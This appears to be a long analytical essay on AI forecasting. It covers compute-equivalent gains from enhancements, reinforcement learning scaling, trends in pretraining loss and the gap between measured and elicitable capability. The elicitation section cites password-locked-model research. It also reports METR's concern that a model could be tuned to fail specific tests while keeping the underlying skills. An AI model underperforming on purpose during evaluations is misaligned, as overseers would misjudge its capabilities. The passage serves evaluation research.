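Without the enhancement, a model would need 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute to match the enhanced model on the cyberattack test, which is five times a threshold of 10²⁶. The developer used only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the threshold. If the enhancement required fine-tuning that used 1% as much compute as the original run, the total would be 5.05 × 10²⁵. A rule based on training FLOP would cover the larger, unenhanced model but not the smaller, enhanced one, even though the two do equally well on the test.

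However, the model isn't equivalent to a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model in general. More pre-training tends to improve a model at most things, while many enhancements help with only a few. If the same enhancement has a gain of 1.5 on a biology test, the model performs on that test like one trained with 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still below the threshold. If it doesn't help on a third test, the equivalent remains 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator who wanted one figure for "effective compute" would have to decide which test to base it on.

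### Other tests, other sizes and combined techniques

Gains vary widely between tests that look similar. Toolformer's gain was more than 20 on factual questions and more than 7 on another set of questions, but it barely improved at translation, although one of its tools was a translation system. Letting a model look up similar passages in a database gave a gain of 43 at predicting one collection of text and almost none on two others. A forecaster can therefore infer little about biology from a large gain at programming. A small average gain also doesn't rule out a large one on a dangerous task that nobody has tested.

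A gain can also change with the size of the model. For example, a score might rise by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute without an enhancement and by 18 points with it. If the enhanced model is 12 points ahead at 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain there is 10. At 10²⁶ FLOP the lead is 18 points, so the gain is 10^(18/12), or about 32. At 10²⁴ FLOP the gain is only about 3. A developer who measured the technique on a small model would badly underestimate its effect on a large one.

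The definition is ambiguous here because the two curves are not parallel. Davidson and colleagues note that one could equally well ask how much compute an enhanced model saves while matching the original score. In the invented example at 10²⁵ FLOP, the enhanced model can drop 12 points and still match the original. Its score falls by 18 points for each tenfold reduction in compute, so it saves a factor of 10^(12/18), or 4.6, whereas the original model would need 10 times the compute to match the enhanced one. Both factors correctly describe the same enhancement.

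There is experimental evidence that the curves for reinforcement learning are not parallel. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess because it let them control every stage of training. They pre-trained language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written in chess moves, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was right. Across 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, the score approximately followed

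score = R₀ + B × log₁₀(C / C₀)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the score at a reference amount C₀. B is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. It was larger for models that had pre-trained on more games, and grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Better pre-trained models also started from a higher score. The researchers saw the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model that they pre-trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. These models are tiny by current standards, and the formula covers only the early part of training, before the gains level off. Still, it gives a good reason to expect that the same reinforcement learning will add more to a stronger base model.

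Research on pre-training methods also finds that the compute saved by an improvement can depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Other changes, such as the choice of optimiser, gave about the same benefit at every scale tested. So some gains carry over to larger models, but a developer can't know which without testing at several sizes.

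Multiplying gains is also unreliable. If their effects were independent, solved examples in the prompt, chain of thought and a verifier would together be worth about 6,100 times the training compute (26 × 9 × 26). They almost certainly aren't independent, because a verifier can't correct a mistake that chain of thought has already prevented. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them. For pre-training methods, Gundlach and colleagues found that the separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the methods used together gave a gain of 7.9. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested methods meant to work at any scale and measured a combined gain of at most 3.5 in small models.

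DeepMind added six post-training techniques one after another to a billion-parameter version of AlphaCode, its programming system, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two of the techniques accounted for most of the improvement, and three were followed by a slightly lower score. A 300-million-parameter model with all six did better than the larger model with none, so the full set was equivalent to more than a sixfold increase in training compute. When techniques are combined, measuring the gain of the whole set is much better than calculating it from the parts.

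### When the scaling curve is flat or missing

The compute-equivalent gain depends as much on how scores rise with training compute without the enhancement as on the enhancement itself. According to Epoch AI's *compute vs accuracy*, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP score close to random guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions. Above that level, scores rise by around 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

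If an enhancement adds 6 points to a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is about 3 (10^0.5), because matching it through pre-training would take half of a tenfold step on the logarithmic scale. If it adds the same 6 points to a model trained with 10²² FLOP, the gain is about 300. That model is on the flat part of the curve, so it would first need 100 times the compute to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and then about three times as much again. The second gain is a hundred times larger mostly because a little extra pre-training would have been useless to that model.

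Sometimes the curve even slopes downwards. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, Davidson and colleagues found that a 175-billion-parameter model did worse than a 52-billion-parameter one. Chain of thought raised the smaller model's score, yet the formula gave a gain of 0.05, which would ordinarily mean that chain of thought had badly hurt performance. They rejected that result as meaningless. For competition mathematics, a curve fitted to PaLM's scores implied that fine-tuning on scientific papers and taking a majority vote among many answers were together worth 1.2 million times the compute. They also considered some of these estimates implausibly high.

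Base models may be a poor reference in general. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared base and post-trained models and found that base models' scores often fell as compute rose, whereas the best scores after post-training rose much more steadily. The gap between the two also depended on the task. A forecaster could instead draw the curve through post-trained models, but this would measure the gain over ordinary post-training, which is different from the gain over no post-training and probably smaller.

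Some results have no C′. A bare language model can't browse a website, run a program or operate laboratory equipment, however much text it is trained on. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no value for several kinds of scaffolding, including an agent that planned and carried out chemical syntheses with laboratory hardware. This is a serious gap in a measure meant to help with dangerous capabilities, since real attacks tend to require such actions. One could compare one agent design with another, but that would leave out the gain from using an agent at all.

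A very large C′ may also be impossible in practice. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) warns that there isn't enough text for a pre-training run many orders of magnitude larger than the biggest at the time. So if a leading model had a gain of 10,000, nobody could build the model it would be compared with.

### Estimates for reasoning models

The same analysis is the source of the most widely used figure for reasoning models, about a tenfold gain. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1-high. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about nine times as much. For Anthropic's models, Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found gains ranging from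 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of around 10.

The Claude comparison assumed that the two models differed only in their reasoning training. Epoch AI thought this plausible because Anthropic had described Claude 3.7 without extended thinking as an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". The choice of curve is a bigger problem. Epoch AI's wider set of models gained 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, o1-high's 29-point lead over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond would be worth 10^(29/12), or about 260 times the compute, instead of the nine times implied by OpenAI's curve. Later GPT models probably also had better data and methods, which makes OpenAI's curve steeper than compute alone would. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could lead it to underestimate the gain.

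The figure also varies by task. With its largest reasoning budget, Claude 3.7's gain was four times higher on a practice version of the AIME mathematics contest than on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed practically no benefit from reasoning, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. One of the smallest gains was on a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. Reasoning helps on a broader range of tasks than most of the 2023 enhancements did, though benchmarks tend to use questions with checkable answers, which suit reasoning models best.

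Epoch AI attributed roughly half of the gain to reasoning training and half to letting the model think for longer. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), objected that Claude 3.7 wrote about twice as much as its predecessor even with its thinking mode turned off. He compared the models at equal length and found that longer reasoning supplied 63% of the improvement on GPQA Diamond, 82% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark and 92% on the practice AIME. A gain of 10 therefore applies to a model at a particular token budget, and the same model may have a much smaller gain with a short budget.

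Policy writers took up the tenfold figure, usually without its range. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, names the three benchmarks behind it but gives only the figure 10, whereas Epoch AI gave a range of 1 to 100 for Claude. He also estimated how inference compute trades off against training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with ten times as much compute needed about 111,000. He calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but his token counts give a factor of 14. Depending on which factor is used, ten times the inference compute is worth about five to seven times the training compute, within the range of 3 to 10 in Ord's 2025 governance report.

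This figure of ten is easy to confuse with an estimate of yearly software progress. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* (February 2026) gives a guess that better software of every kind cuts the training compute needed for a given ability about tenfold each year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the yearly rate at 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025. Both rates cover all of training, including better pre-training data, and don't isolate the contribution of any one technique. Epoch AI adds that existing estimates don't fully capture post-training because companies publish too little about the compute they use for it.

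## How fast post-training can grow and whether pre-training is catching up

Reasoning models improved quickly in 2024 and 2025 partly because reinforcement learning was such a small share of the budget that developers could multiply it at little cost. Suppose it takes 5% of a model's training compute and pre-training takes the other 95%. If pre-training stays the same, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total to

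0.95 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.45

times what it was. A hundred times as much raises it to 0.95 + 100 × 0.05 = 5.95 times. The first tenfold step adds 45% to the budget, while the second multiplies the enlarged budget by about four.

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, about three months' growth would cover a developer's first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, and another year's growth would cover the second. Once reinforcement learning uses nearly all training compute, each further tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

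### The forecast of a slowdown

Reasoning training was growing much faster than that at the time. OpenAI published a chart showing o3 with ten times as much training compute as o1, a model only four months older. The chart almost certainly counts only reasoning training, because its earliest version of o1 scored about 25% on the AIME mathematics contest with one ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with so little training in total would be very unlikely to score that high. OpenAI gave no absolute figures, so Epoch AI turned to three models with better documentation.

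| Model | Reinforcement learning compute | Share of the base model's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10²³ FLOP | About 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | About 10²³ FLOP | Less than 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Less than 10²⁰ FLOP | Less than 0.01% |

All three models did well on benchmarks, so a good score is weak evidence of how much reinforcement learning a model has had. Nvidia and Microsoft could use less of it partly because they had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning generated by other companies' models (R1 for Nvidia and OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft).

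R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, at a time when the largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Starting from R1's level and growing tenfold every four months, reasoning training would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine months. Epoch AI therefore forecast that reasoning training would reach the largest total budgets perhaps within a year and then slow to about fourfold growth a year, and that progress in reasoning models might slow too. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic expected in early 2025 that this growth would reach the limits of their computing infrastructure within one or two years. A shortage of suitable problems to train on could have stopped it sooner.

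Reinforcement learning compute seems to have caught up with pre-training compute about on schedule. According to a comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used almost as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and GPT-5 possibly did too. How fast reinforcement learning compute grew afterwards is harder to establish because the leading developers keep the compute behind their 2026 models secret.

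Benchmark scores give some indirect evidence. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at each company's best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the public index on which Anthropic modelled its AECI. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and both then kept rising at a roughly constant rate. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that help with its research, but nostalgebraist asks whether it came instead from large-scale reinforcement learning arriving a year later than at OpenAI. If so, each company would get the boost only once. Neither company's scores show the slowdown that Epoch AI thought possible, but pre-training was improving again by 2026, which could have hidden a slowdown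 in the returns from reinforcement learning.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, in this case GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reaches this conclusion for the final training run only. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

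Epoch AI illustrates the choice between pre-training and post-training with round figures. GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning techniques, $2 million of post-training could produce the same overall performance from a base model that cost only $20 million to pre-train. Post-training offered OpenAI a much better return on its limited compute.

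OpenAI could in principle have applied the same post-training techniques to GPT-4.5, or kept training the smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because a larger model takes longer to run through its practice tasks, new methods need many trial runs, and good training problems take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and some people had been expecting a GPT-5 since November 2023. So OpenAI scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result. This is an outsider's reconstruction, but it fits OpenAI's loss figures, which show a lower loss for GPT-4.5 than for the models that came just before and after it.

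Other companies made similar choices. Although the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but didn't clearly beat the best rival models. A forecaster who ranked models by training compute in this period would have put several at the top that weren't the most capable.

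Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop in training compute and probably use more than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon be so large that tripling it would nearly triple the total, and OpenAI was about to bring far more chips online. The prediction has probably come true, though OpenAI hasn't published a FLOP count to confirm it. Mowshowitz puts GPT-5.5 about level with GPT-4.5 on OpenAI's loss chart and describes the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 as a huge leap. That much improvement would normally take a lot more compute, but better data and algorithms also lower the loss.

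### What more reinforcement learning buys

Epoch AI thought that tripling post-training compute had been at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Ord estimated much smaller gains from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's published curves for o1 and found that ten times as much reinforcement learning compute improved scores about as much as three times as much inference compute, and that 10,000 times as much matched a hundredfold increase in inference compute. He also took a tenfold increase in inference compute to be about two-thirds as effective as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. By these figures, reinforcement learning compute must grow a thousandfold to match a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

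Ord thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching a model to make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in his example. The longer reasoning adds to the cost of every task, whereas a developer pays for the training only once.

Grok 4 may have had 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning as an early version of the same model. If so, Ord's figures imply that the early version should perform as well as Grok 4 when given 100 times as much inference compute. Critics doubt this, arguing that training raises the score at which a model levels off, however long it runs. The experiments by Yue and colleagues give Ord some support, since their base models caught up on short problems after enough attempts. But a user without an answer key would still have to pick out the correct attempt, and on a long task there may be no correct attempt.

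Another objection concerns the cause of the poor returns, which Ord linked to how little information a verdict of right or wrong contains. If each unit of reinforcement learning compute carried 10,000 times less information than a unit of pre-training compute, a plot of scores against the logarithm of compute would shift to the right but keep the same slope. The slope would be lower only if training became less efficient as it went on.

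Longer attempts could have that effect. In DeepSeek's training run, the average attempt grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps n, total compute C grows with n², so a hundredfold increase in compute pays for only ten times as many steps. If scores also rise with the logarithm of the number of steps, then

score gain ∝ log n = ½ log C

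and the slope is half what it would be at constant length. This explains a factor of two, whereas Ord's estimate requires a factor of three. Developers could also limit the length of attempts, or collect more and better problems as compute becomes the larger expense. One critic's guess is a factor of 1.5 to 2, which means that a 30- to 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning would match a tenfold increase in pre-training.

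Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes the claim that recent gains depend on ever-higher spending per task. One way to check is to compare growth in the cost of running models with growth in the length of tasks they can finish. If task length is growing faster, models are getting more done with each unit of inference compute.

Controlled experiments are more informative than curves read off a company's launch charts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours varying the details of reinforcement learning and measuring the results. They fitted each run with an S-shaped curve:

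score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. In an invented example with B = 1, a model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches 45% at C_mid. Ten times that compute adds about 12 points, bringing the score to about 57%, and another tenfold increase adds about 2 more, bringing it to just under 60%.

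Most of the details the researchers varied, such as how to average the loss or order the problems, changed how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling but left the ceiling about the same. Larger models and models allowed to write longer answers had higher ceilings. The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it for a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

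A developer can therefore forecast a reinforcement learning run from its early part, much as it would a pre-training run. But the experiments measured scores on held-out problems similar to those in training, so the curves don't predict how far the skill would carry over to unfamiliar tasks. The ceiling is also specific to the model and training recipe, so a flattening curve may only mean that the developer needs a better base model. At least one company had a better base model by 2026.

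### The 2026 fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's loss figures cover 13 models released since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss (log-perplexity) against release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased internal model, which Mowshowitz says is a further step ahead.

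The new rate is unusual. Under the 2020 scaling law, which has an exponent of 0.05, compute would have to grow roughly 45-fold a year to produce it from a starting loss of 0.9, compared with 1.6-fold a year for the old rate.

OpenAI's code may follow a different curve, but some evidence suggests that an exponent of 0.05 isn't far too low. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic measured its own base models on private code. Loss fell by between 4% and 10% for each tenfold increase in compute, less than the 11% that an exponent of 0.05 implies. If OpenAI's models behave similarly, ordinary growth in compute can't account for the new rate, so either its methods and data improved a great deal or it suddenly used much more compute.

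gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that both happened and that neither need be a sign of faster research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pre-training problems, applied all the improvements it had saved up, and had plenty of unused compute for larger runs. Spud and the later models came five or six months apart, which leaves enough time for a large run of three or four months. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

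The delay alone would make the bend look sharper than the underlying progress. Averaged over the two slow years and the nine months since February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.06 a year. That is still 2.7 times the old rate, but much less than seven times. If the catch-up account is right, the loss should also fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog. Pachocki expects the opposite. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports his view that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

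The exact figures are also uncertain. The data cover 13 models over four years, so a few releases determine the second slope. Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, because the test text is code and recent models are trained with more emphasis on code.

Measured ability also did not accelerate as much as the fall in loss. METR's researchers have pointed out that OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two capability indices, one of them the ECI, stayed on theirs. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, they proposed on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Such differences would affect index scores, since models can reason at length on those tests, but not loss, which depends only on predicting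 existing text. METR calls this a hypothesis and says its note had less review than its usual reports. Whatever the explanation, a forecaster shouldn't assume that a sevenfold faster fall in loss means a sevenfold faster rise in dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic's losses, which Kaplan published in reply, have also fallen, but without the same long stall. By 机器之心's figures, the loss went from 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 0.238 for an internal model in August 2026, or about 7% a year. OpenAI's fell by roughly 2% a year before its bend. The loss for Anthropic's best internal model in November was another 5% lower after only three months, which may be the start of an acceleration or just the difference between two models. Anthropic's steadier curve makes it more likely that OpenAI's bend partly reflects its own delays. It also shows that OpenAI is not the only lab whose pre-training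 has improved.

### How much models improve at a fixed loss

If post-training really does outweigh everything that happens before it, models whose base models have the same loss should improve almost as fast as the best models overall. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this on models whose parameters anyone can download. He took 19 reasoning models with known base models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss on text newer than its training data, adjusted for differences in how the models split text into tokens, and fitted

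ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

Models gain an estimated c = 6.9 points a year when the loss of the base model stays the same (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models overall were gaining 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have happened at a fixed loss (interval 35% to 75%).

The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or a miscellaneous mixture. That makes Ord's worry about code less serious, at least for open models. Ivanov is much less sure that the 52% applies to the leading companies' closed models. Open models may also benefit more from being fine-tuned on stronger models' answers, as Nvidia and Microsoft did with theirs. That gain would appear in the estimate as progress at a fixed loss.

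For open models, post-training and longer reasoning contributed about as much to progress as better base models did. This falls short of the premise that post-training outweighs scale, if scale means all of pre-training. The premise is better supported if scale means training compute alone, because base models also improved through better data and algorithms, so compute accounts for less than half of the progress.

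The figure comes from a period when base models were improving too, so it can't show how far post-training would get if they stopped. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also say it's unclear to what extent further progress in post-training depends on better base models. The ceilings in the ScaleRL experiments and the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, in which better pre-trained models gained more from the same reinforcement learning, suggest that it does to some extent. Neither result shows where the ceiling lies for a leading company's models.

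### Telling the causes apart

A developer can make a model more capable without using more training compute by improving its pre-training algorithms, data or post-training, or by distilling a larger model into it. A forecaster needs to know which of these caused a gain, because better pre-training tends to help with most tasks, while better post-training often helps with only a few.

Outsiders can use public evidence to separate the effects of post-training from those of pre-training fairly well. They can compare the scores of models with similar losses, using the two companies' figures or their own measurements of open models.

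The effects of post-training are harder to separate from those of inference compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months. One of its four measures, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at that test and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. That would suggest that training caused the acceleration on the other three measures, but the five-attempt limit also restricts how much a model can gain from inference compute.

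Researchers can separate the effects of data and algorithms in pre-training by training the same model on different data and different models on the same data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did this with public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than on loss, because loss depends partly on how closely the training data resemble the test text. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better training recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year.

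The largest of these models used 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten million times less than a run of 10²⁶, and the balance may be different at the larger scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They add that many algorithmic improvements were valuable because they made very large runs possible, a benefit that experiments on small models can't measure. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many algorithmic improvements save more compute in larger runs, as the Transformer did. If a developer adopts one and scales up at the same time, there is no single correct way to divide the gain between the algorithm and the extra compute.

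Outsiders can't separate efficiency from compute for the leading companies' models, because the companies publish loss without the training FLOP behind it. Raschka wrote that he would still love to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who thinks efficiency accounts for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Efficiency gains can be large. Magic matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about one-fiftieth of the compute, or roughly half of what GPT-3 used in 2020. The reduction was 48-fold on private code, 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. These figures combine the effects of better data and better algorithms, and they measure loss rather than what a finished model can do.

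Distillation is the hardest to detect from outside. When a developer pre-trains a small model on text generated by a large one, the improvement can look like the result of better data, and when it fine-tunes the small model on the large one's answers, the improvement looks like the result of better post-training. The small model's FLOP count leaves out the compute used to train the large one, and Epoch AI asks whether it should be included. Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning, but it was trained on examples generated by o3-mini, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train o3-mini. An outsider could separate this effect from the others only if developers disclosed which models generated their training data.

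## Why tests understate what a model can be made to do

Every comparison so far has relied on test scores, which depend partly on how hard the testers worked to get a good performance out of the model. Evaluators call that work elicitation. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, but it may also have misread the instructions, refused to help, lacked a tool it needed or run out of tokens before it finished. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and what a capable, motivated user could get from it.

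Testers therefore learn more from a success than from a failure. A model that completes a task without guessing or having seen the answer can do the task, but a failure shows only that one combination of prompt, tools and budget didn't work. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself, would get the model to exhibit it. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt isn't. To prove that a model lacks a capability, a tester would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, and there are too many to try.

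This definition leaves out what a user could gain by fine-tuning, which matters if anyone can download or steal the model's parameters. The size of the elicitation gap therefore depends on the user's access to the model. Someone who uses it through a company's website can change the prompt and build software around it, while someone with the parameters can also retrain it.

### Deciding which failures count

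METR has published guidelines for estimating what a user could get from a model with a plausible amount of further work, without making the evaluator do all that work first. It gives three reasons for not testing the model as it stands. Someone may modify the model after it is released or stolen, or inside the company. Even if the parameters stay secure, many users will try prompts and tools that the testers didn't think of. And a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the test's particular tasks while keeping the underlying skills, which is harder to get away with if the evaluator tries to improve the score.

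The evaluator divides the tasks into a development set for practice and a test set that stays untouched until the end. The work then goes roughly as follows:

1. Give the model at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, and put it in the best available scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps.
2. Run it on the development set, find out why it fails, and fix the most important causes. Continue until no superficial failures remain and the evaluator has dealt with every major type of failure, or at least with the top five.
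3. Run it on the test set. Correct superficial failures there too, but let the others stand.

The test set is kept separate because an evaluator who improved an agent on the same tasks used for its final score would partly be measuring how well the agent fitted those tasks. A much better result on the development set than on the test set is a warning that the agent has been tailored to the development tasks.

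METR calls superficial failures "spurious". Examples include a bug that cuts off the end of the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and an answer the model submits without checking despite having plenty of tokens left. A bug fix or a little training would remove such problems on almost any task, so the evaluator may repair the run and continue, or count it as a success. Real failures, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. The evaluator has to try to correct them on the development set but can't excuse them on the test set. Some failures come from trade-offs. An agent that checks every step may do well on one task and run out of tokens on another. The evaluator can either patch these failures or attempt a general fix during development and accept whatever failures remain.

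Deciding which failures are real takes judgement, and an evaluator who wanted a low score could count too many. METR offers some criteria to limit this. A bad habit is probably superficial if an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it, and if it recurs in the same direction. A model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are has a habit that training could remove, whereas one that errs in both directions probably has poor judgement. METR also wants a written explanation of every failed run, so that a third party can check the evaluator's decisions. It considers a drop in the total score after the evaluator excludes or repeats some runs a warning sign.

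At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to improve it. This is probably the most valuable step, because it checks whether the evaluators missed something. But METR hadn't yet run a full evaluation this way when it wrote the guidelines, and it describes them as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

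Attackers differ in how much they could plausibly enhance a model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* proposes comparing the testers' labour and skills with those of the attackers they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and its members are probably more skilled. If they can't get dangerous help from the model with current methods, the terrorists probably can't either. But the same team might be a poor substitute for a state's intelligence agency.

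### What extra effort added to GPT-4 and its successors

In 2024, METR tried to measure how much elicitation could improve GPT-4's performance. It collected 195 tasks in 12 groups, including programming puzzles, faulty servers to repair, questions that needed web research and two easy hacking exercises. Each agent could run commands, see the results and continue, using up to 500,000 tokens per task.

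With the simplest scaffolding, GPT-4's base model completed 5% of the tasks. OpenAI's June 2023 version, which had the same base model but more post-training, completed 30% with that scaffolding. METR's best agent improved by about as much when METR switched it from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then improved the prompts, added tools and trained a second model to choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%.

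The 8-point gain from the last step was not statistically significant. Each of the two scores has a margin of error of 6 points, so the gain has a margin of about 8.5 points if we treat the scores as independent. The data are compatible with no improvement and with one of 16 points. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a competently fine-tuned model dramatically more capable as an agent, though METR still expected "substantial headroom to remain".

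Some features of the experiment probably exaggerated the gains. METR chose tasks it expected to be suitably difficult for these agents and left out some groups of tasks on which an agent using a newer GPT-4 never succeeded. The resulting set may magnify differences between agents of about this level. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. A better prompt would have raised the 5% starting score and made OpenAI's post-training look less important.

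Other features of the study probably made the gains look too small. The tasks didn't focus on dangerous abilities, which may be further from what OpenAI had already trained for and so have more room for easy improvement. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, which offered less control than direct access to the parameters. METR also didn't try some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations.

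METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) made a similar check on newer models, testing whether the companies' own coding agents would outperform METR's general-purpose scaffolding. It compared time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's scaffolding in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, so neither was clearly better. GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result.

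This supports the view that different scaffolding adds little, but Claude Code and Codex are designed mainly to work alongside a person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering more help to a nonexistent user, which METR's guidelines would treat as a superficial failure. The researcher thought small changes, such as prompting the model not to give up early, might moderately improve the results.

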